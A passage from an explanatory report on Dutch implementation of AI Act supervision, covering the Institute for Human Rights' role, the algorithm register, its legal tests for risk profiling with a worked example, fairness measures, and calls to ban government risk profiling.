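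That last rule does not cover exchange between the Institute and a market surveillance authority. The AI Act requires the authority to inform the Institute in certain cases. Beyond those cases, the bill's general rule on sharing information with other public bodies applies only to bodies that a minister has designated. It would be simpler to name the Institute in the law. The AFM, too, wanted changes to the division of tasks, capacity and data sharing, though it considered the bill workable, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026).

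After the consultation, the bill still had to go to the Council of State for advice and then through both houses of parliament. The cabinet also said it would submit the bill to the lower house only once it had found all the money. On 17 November, three members of parliament proposed a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.* (2026), which states that no money is reserved from 2028 for supervising the AI Act and monitoring its impact on fundamental rights. They asked the government to work out what was needed before the spring budget memorandum of 2027. If the cabinet keeps to its condition, the bill may well have to wait for that memorandum.

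### What the Institute asked for and what it received

The Institute had set four conditions in September 2024. It wanted supervision to cover all Charter rights, including legal protection and social rights, with priority for those most at risk. It wanted to work proactively through public information, research and advice, because the benefits scandal had shown that waiting for reports of violations was not enough. It needed extra money so that its existing work would not suffer. It also wanted a clear division of tasks and good cooperation with the AP, the market surveillance authorities and others.

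On 18 October the Institute sent its formal advice to the ministers. According to the summary in *College becomes fundamental rights supervisor Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it now also asked for the power to investigate discriminatory government action. Without this power, the Institute could obtain the documentation of a police or migration system but could not judge whether the government had discriminated.

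The government met the condition on scope when it designated the Institute for fundamental rights in the broad sense. The Institute had also hoped to test systems against the Dutch constitution and human rights treaties, but the list includes only the Charter. The Institute has started working proactively, for example through its overview for supervisors and its advice to the Senate. The division of tasks is clear on paper, but the detailed agreements with other authorities depend on the bill. The consultation version does not appear to amend the Institute's founding act, so the Institute still lacks the extra power of investigation.

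Less is known about funding than about the other conditions. The Institute expected limited one-off funding in 2025 to prepare for its role, and asked for permanent funding that would increase in steps from 2026. It did not name an amount in its September paper, and wanted the cabinet to decide in the spring of 2025. The amount it eventually received is not public. The three members of parliament based their motion on Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires member states to give their competent authorities sufficient resources. In the bill, the competent authorities are the market surveillance authorities and the authority that approves certification bodies. The Institute is neither, so it probably cannot rely on that article for its budget.

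### One supervisor or several

Many of the experts the Ministry of the Interior consulted in 2022 thought a single supervisor for all algorithms was impossible. The effect of an algorithm depends on where an organisation uses it, and a school inspector knows more about admission tests than a general AI supervisor does. Another reason to involve more than one body in overseeing fundamental rights is that the AP would be market surveillance authority, coordinator, GDPR enforcer and rights authority for data protection at the same time. For most government systems, the Institute would be the only other rights authority involved.

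The drawback is that cases can get lost between authorities. The cooperation agreements could reduce that risk by specifying when the AP must contact the Institute. For instance, the AP could tell the Institute about every investigation into a system that selects people for checks, even if it has not yet found signs of discrimination. This would be more reliable than expecting each inspector to recognise a question of equality law, but it would give the Institute more files to read.

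Sharing the work has probably also slowed implementation, since so many authorities had to agree on a structure, but it does not explain the whole delay. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (February 2026), the AP rated progress on the rules and powers for AI supervision as "insufficient", a lower rating than six months earlier. It attributed the slow implementation of the AI Act partly to delays in designating supervisors, funding them and developing standards, and a single supervisor would also have needed funding and standards.

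Capacity is the more serious problem. The Institute is small and has to keep up its existing work. The AP is much larger, but its budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. The division of tasks is sensible, but if both organisations are short of staff, the AP will have less time to involve the Institute, and the Institute will have less time to respond.

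The Institute's 2024 plan included an interim evaluation in 2027 of the tasks, cooperation and funding. Because the duties for Annex III systems now start in December of that year, there will be hardly any cases to evaluate.

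## The algorithm register and the safeguards the Institute wants made binding

Supervisors can only investigate an algorithm if they know it exists. Since December 2022, Dutch public bodies have been able to describe their algorithms in the algorithm register, a public website. An entry gives general information, such as the responsible body, a contact address and whether the algorithm is in use, and describes the data, the technology and the supplier. It also covers the algorithm's purpose and impact, its legal basis, the role of staff, the management of risks and any impact assessments. The body writes the entry itself and can keep it general, for instance if it fears that fraudsters would learn how it selects people.

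### How complete the register is

Publication is still voluntary under Dutch law. In 2022 the cabinet said it would make registration compulsory, but has since relied mainly on encouragement.

The parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s.* (Dassen, 2021) asked the government to make the planned register compulsory so that people could check decisions that affect them. After the register launched, a large majority of the lower house backed a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz calling on the government to register all new high-risk algorithms in central government and carry out an IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment, on each of them. According to the IT news site Computable, the motion was a response to how little public bodies used the register and the IAMA. A motion puts political pressure on the government but does not itself place a legal duty on an agency or municipality.

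The AP noticed a significant increase in registrations in the second half of 2023. In its autumn 2023 report, it still wanted public bodies to register faster and asked for more concrete plans to make registration compulsory for high-risk uses. In another report on algorithm risks, it called for a deadline for high-risk algorithms.

The number of algorithms missing from the register is uncertain. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, said the register contained about 2 percent of impactful government algorithms. That percentage is based on an estimated total. The government had said in 2023 that it did not know how many high-risk algorithms central government used, and that the register would have to show this. But even if the estimated total was ten times too high, about four out of five impactful algorithms were missing.

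The AI Act will separately require public bodies to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, although this will have little effect before the rules for Annex III systems start in December 2027. The public will not be able to see the entries on policing and migration, and the Act does not cover simple handwritten profiles. A Dutch bill on testing algorithms, which was opened to public comment on the government's consultation website, would make publication in the national register compulsory.

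The Institute is not known to have said whether the register itself should be compulsory. Its demands for transparency go further than the register in one respect, because they concern what the government tells the individual.

### Why publication alone gives no remedy

A register entry describes a system in general, but someone with a complaint needs to know what happened in their own case. The Open State Foundation gives the example of a man who wants to object to the official valuation of his flat, which is higher than for other flats of the same size in his building. He cannot resolve the problem on the municipality's digital platform or reach a person. Even a complete register entry would not tell him which data about his flat were wrong or who could correct them.

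Discrimination is harder still to detect. In a paper of 13 May 2022 for the lower house's committee on digital affairs, the Institute said that people often do not know that an organisation has used AI. Those who do know usually lack the output data and expertise to judge whether it discriminates. Officials may not notice either, because people tend to trust computer output. There were few Dutch cases of discrimination by AI, but the Institute thought it more likely that discrimination was hidden than that it was absent. Geel was chair at the time, but the paper does not name her and its positions are the Institute's.

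The Institute called for compulsory transparency about the use and workings of algorithms. Its position paper of 29 June 2023, summarised in the government discussion paper *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, made the demand more specific. Public bodies would have to report and explain their use of algorithms in every individual decision. If an algorithm really had to stay secret, an independent body would first have to test it against human rights, and the result would be binding.

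The Institute's proposed duty to mention the algorithm in decisions would help people who receive a decision, but it could miss others. If a municipality selects a welfare recipient for a check and finds nothing wrong, it may never take a new decision in which it could mention the algorithm. That person can still belong to a group that the municipality checks too often. The proposal would therefore work better if the duty also covered the selection.

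The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, takes a similar position. According to Computable, he wants the government to always state and explain its use of algorithms, for example in the letter accompanying a decision. He also wants courts to examine the effect of algorithms even if nobody asks them to, since discrimination in the run-up to a decision almost always affects whether the decision is lawful. That would address a problem from the benefits scandal, when courts looked mainly at the written grounds for a decision.

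In the discussion paper, the government took the view that general administrative law and the GDPR already provide clear standards for algorithms, and asked for opinions on whether to add new ones. The paper also lists problems that others had raised, including that public bodies and courts have to rely on a fragmented set of rules. The existing duty to give reasons for a decision is useful, but people can hardly challenge the reasons for a selection they do not know about. During a debate in the 2024–2025 parliamentary year, recorded in *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, the member of parliament Barbara Kathmann said that people selected for fraud checks need a clear route to justice as well as transparency.

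### Supervision and duties on users

The Institute wrote in May 2022 that government AI also needed expert supervision, because equality law depends on individual complaints. It cited research on municipalities that use algorithms, which found that they had made no special arrangements for legal protection and that the staff who handled objections often worked separately from colleagues who understood the technology. A municipality could therefore receive several objections caused by the same fault without correcting the system.

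The Institute also wanted legal requirements for organisations that use AI, before and during use. Its example was a recruitment bill that would require employers to verify that any system they use does not discriminate. A developer can test such a system in general, but the employer decides which jobs and applicants to use it for.

The Institute also suggested reversing the burden of proof if an organisation cannot be transparent about its AI system. The organisation would then have to prove that it had not discriminated, which would give it a good reason to keep proper records. This is perhaps the most useful of the Institute's ideas for an individual complainant, although the complainant would still have to know that the organisation had used AI.

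### The tests for a risk profile

*Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), which replaced a 2021 version, sets out the Institute's detailed standards for selecting people to check. The framework covers race and nationality, and applies to both public bodies and companies. It includes any general criterion for deciding whom to check, whether an algorithm applies it or an official uses it from memory. The Institute urges organisations to use risk profiling with extreme restraint, but acknowledges that the law contains no general ban on it.

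An organisation has to answer these questions in order:

1. Does the profile treat people in comparable situations differently? The answer is always yes, because nobody in the population is yet under suspicion and the profile makes some of them more likely to face a check.
2. Does it use race or nationality directly, for instance through skin colour, migration background or a second passport?
3. Does it do so indirectly? Postcode, income, language skills and vocational education are known to correlate with descent.
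4. Does the law rule out any justification? According to the Institute, it does so for profiles that use race directly and for fully automated profiling. Nationality is acceptable only if citizenship itself is relevant to the offence, as with international sanctions against a country.
5. Does the profile serve a legitimate aim? Enforcing the law usually qualifies.
6. Is it suitable, meaning that it finds more violations than random checks? The organisation has to test this before use, without imposing penalties, and measure the contribution of each criterion.
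7. Is it necessary? It is not if there is a reasonable alternative that makes less of a distinction, even one that costs slightly more or works slightly less well.
8. Is it proportionate? The organisation weighs the gain in effectiveness and the importance of the rule against the unequal effect, the burden of the check and the risk of stigma.

The fourth step is stricter than the text of the GDPR on one point. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but allows exceptions, for example under a law with suitable safeguards. An agency might also argue that selecting someone for a check is not yet such a decision.

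The sixth and seventh steps are the most demanding. An organisation cannot justify a profile by the number of offenders it has caught, because random checks might have caught as many. It also has to use old enforcement data with caution. If inspectors mostly checked one group, they will have found most of their violations there, and a profile built on those results will direct checks at the same group again.

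### An illustration: choosing 400 people to check

Suppose a municipality can check 400 of its 10,000 welfare recipients, 2,000 of whom are of foreign descent (the figures are invented). It compares a random sample with two profiles. Profile B is the same as profile A but without the low-income criterion.

| Method | Foreign descent: checked | Others: checked | Ratio of the rates | Violations found |
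|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 80 (4%) | 320 (4%) | 1 | 20 |
| Profile A | 200 (10%) | 200 (2.5%) | 4 | 60 |
| Profile B | 100 (5%) | 300 (3.75%) | 1.33 | 54 |

Profile A is suitable, since it finds three times as many violations as the random sample. It probably fails the necessity test, because profile B finds only six fewer violations and has a much smaller unequal effect. Profile B still makes an indirect distinction, so the municipality would have to justify it too. Random checks find far fewer violations and may not count as a reasonable alternative. The outcome would then depend on proportionality, including whether the check is a home visit or a comparison of records that the recipient does not notice.

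### What fairness measures can show

Computer scientists have developed many ways to measure whether an algorithm treats groups equally. The Institute commissioned a study from Eindhoven University of Technology on whether these "fairness methods" are enough to test for discrimination in the legal sense. According to the Institute's summary (2026), the study, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), found similarities between the methods and the frameworks for legal assessment.

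The similarity is clearest for the third question in the Institute's framework. The ratio of 4 for profile A compares how often the municipality selects each group, and the Institute used the same comparison to establish a presumption of discrimination in the benefits cases. But a different measure can give the opposite result. If 15 percent of the checks under profile A reveal a violation in each group (30 out of 200), a measure that compares these rates would show no difference, even though recipients of foreign descent are four times as likely to be checked.

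The law does not let the municipality pick whichever measure looks best. Equal success rates may help show that the profile is suitable, but the municipality must still justify the unequal chance of being checked. No measure can determine how serious the fraud is, whether a home visit is too intrusive, or how much inequality is justified by finding more violations.

Measurement also requires data that many public bodies do not have. Under the framework, organisations should regularly check for unequal effects, but in 2022 the Institute saw no apparent basis in the GDPR for using sensitive data to correct bias. The amended AI Act allows this for AI systems under strict conditions. The AP also accepts that the tax administration may use sensitive data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*.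 Outside such cases, an agency can at least remove criteria known to correlate with descent, though it may miss less obvious ones.

### Where the law stops

The Institute had examined gaps in the law in *Risicoprofilering* (2024), a note for a round table in the lower house on 23 May of that year. The note concentrated on the direct use of race. In February 2023 the court of appeal in The Hague had prohibited the border police from using ethnicity to select travellers for checks, even in combination with other factors. Earlier rulings by other Dutch courts had left slightly more room for such use. The Institute did not think a gap would immediately arise if higher courts rejected the Hague court's stricter reading, because the remaining legal tests would still rule out almost any use of race in a profile.

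The Institute instead saw a possible gap in practice. Research for the Ministry of Justice had found only a few methods that demonstrably reduce ethnic profiling in Dutch police checks. A clear prohibition does little if officers act on prejudices they are unaware of, so the Institute asked for investment in training and research. It also wanted an outside body to carry out a compulsory human rights test whenever there was doubt about a profile. The agency would not be allowed to use the profile without approval. This would prevent an agency from deciding for itself that its situation was an urgent exception.

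The Institute's own power is also limited, because its complaints procedure is based on equality law. The General Equal Treatment Act covers race discrimination in social protection, including checks on benefits, and in goods and services. It does not cover most other acts in which the government exercises authority over people, such as a police stop. The constitution and human rights treaties prohibit discrimination there too, but they are not the basis for the complaints procedure.

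A welfare recipient who suspects a discriminatory fraud check can therefore ask the Institute for a judgment, but a driver who suspects a discriminatory police stop has to go to court. Even for benefits, the Act does not cover direct distinctions based on nationality. Because of these gaps, the Institute asked in October 2024 for the power to investigate discriminatory government action. The request is reasonable because police and border checks are among the most intrusive uses of profiling.

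### A ban or strict conditions

In December 2023 Amnesty International (2023) criticised the register and the human rights test for being voluntary, and called for a compulsory, binding test of algorithms that government uses in decisions. By June 2026 it wanted a ban on government use of risk-profiling algorithms and an immediate stop until the ban took effect, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*. It argued, among other things, that there is remarkably little evidence that these algorithms work.

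The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up after the benefits scandal, came close to this position. In May 2026 it concluded that government should stop using data-driven profiling and either take random samples or check everyone. It expected this to reduce the chance of discrimination, be easier to explain and save the government the cost of compensating victims later. According to Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026), the commission repeated the advice in its final report in June. An agency that still wanted to use profiling would first have to show that it was necessary and proportionate, and test it for discriminatory effects.

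That fallback is very similar to the Institute's framework. Both the commission and the Institute would make the agency justify the profile, and the Institute also uses random checks as its baseline. But the commission starts by telling government to stop, while the Institute tells it to be extremely reluctant. If Amnesty is right about the lack of evidence, the difference is small in practice, because a profile that does not demonstrably improve enforcement also fails the Institute's test.

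The case for conditions is stronger where a profile is effective. In the illustration, the municipality would need about 1,200 random checks to find the 60 violations that profile A finds with 400. It would check 240 recipients of foreign descent instead of 200. Random selection removes the inequality between the groups, but it can subject more people who have done nothing wrong to a check. A municipality could accept finding fewer violations, which may be sensible for minor errors in benefits but is harder to defend for serious crime.

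The case for a ban is based on experience with agencies that had to follow the rules themselves. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a profile to select students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents. The checks disproportionately affected students with a migration background, and a later study found that some of the criteria were ineffective. The commission found that DUO had not considered alternatives carefully enough. Equality law already applied, but the government still had to apologise, refund fines and pay compensation.

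A framework that agencies apply to themselves is therefore a weak safeguard, even if its questions are thorough. The Institute's proposal for a binding outside test would address this, but its 2024 note limited the test to doubtful cases. An agency that overlooks an indirect effect will not have any doubts. Requiring outside approval for every profile that selects people for intrusive checks would be safer. DUO is now developing a new system to detect misuse of student grants, and education minister Rianne Letschert has promised an independent check before the agency uses it.
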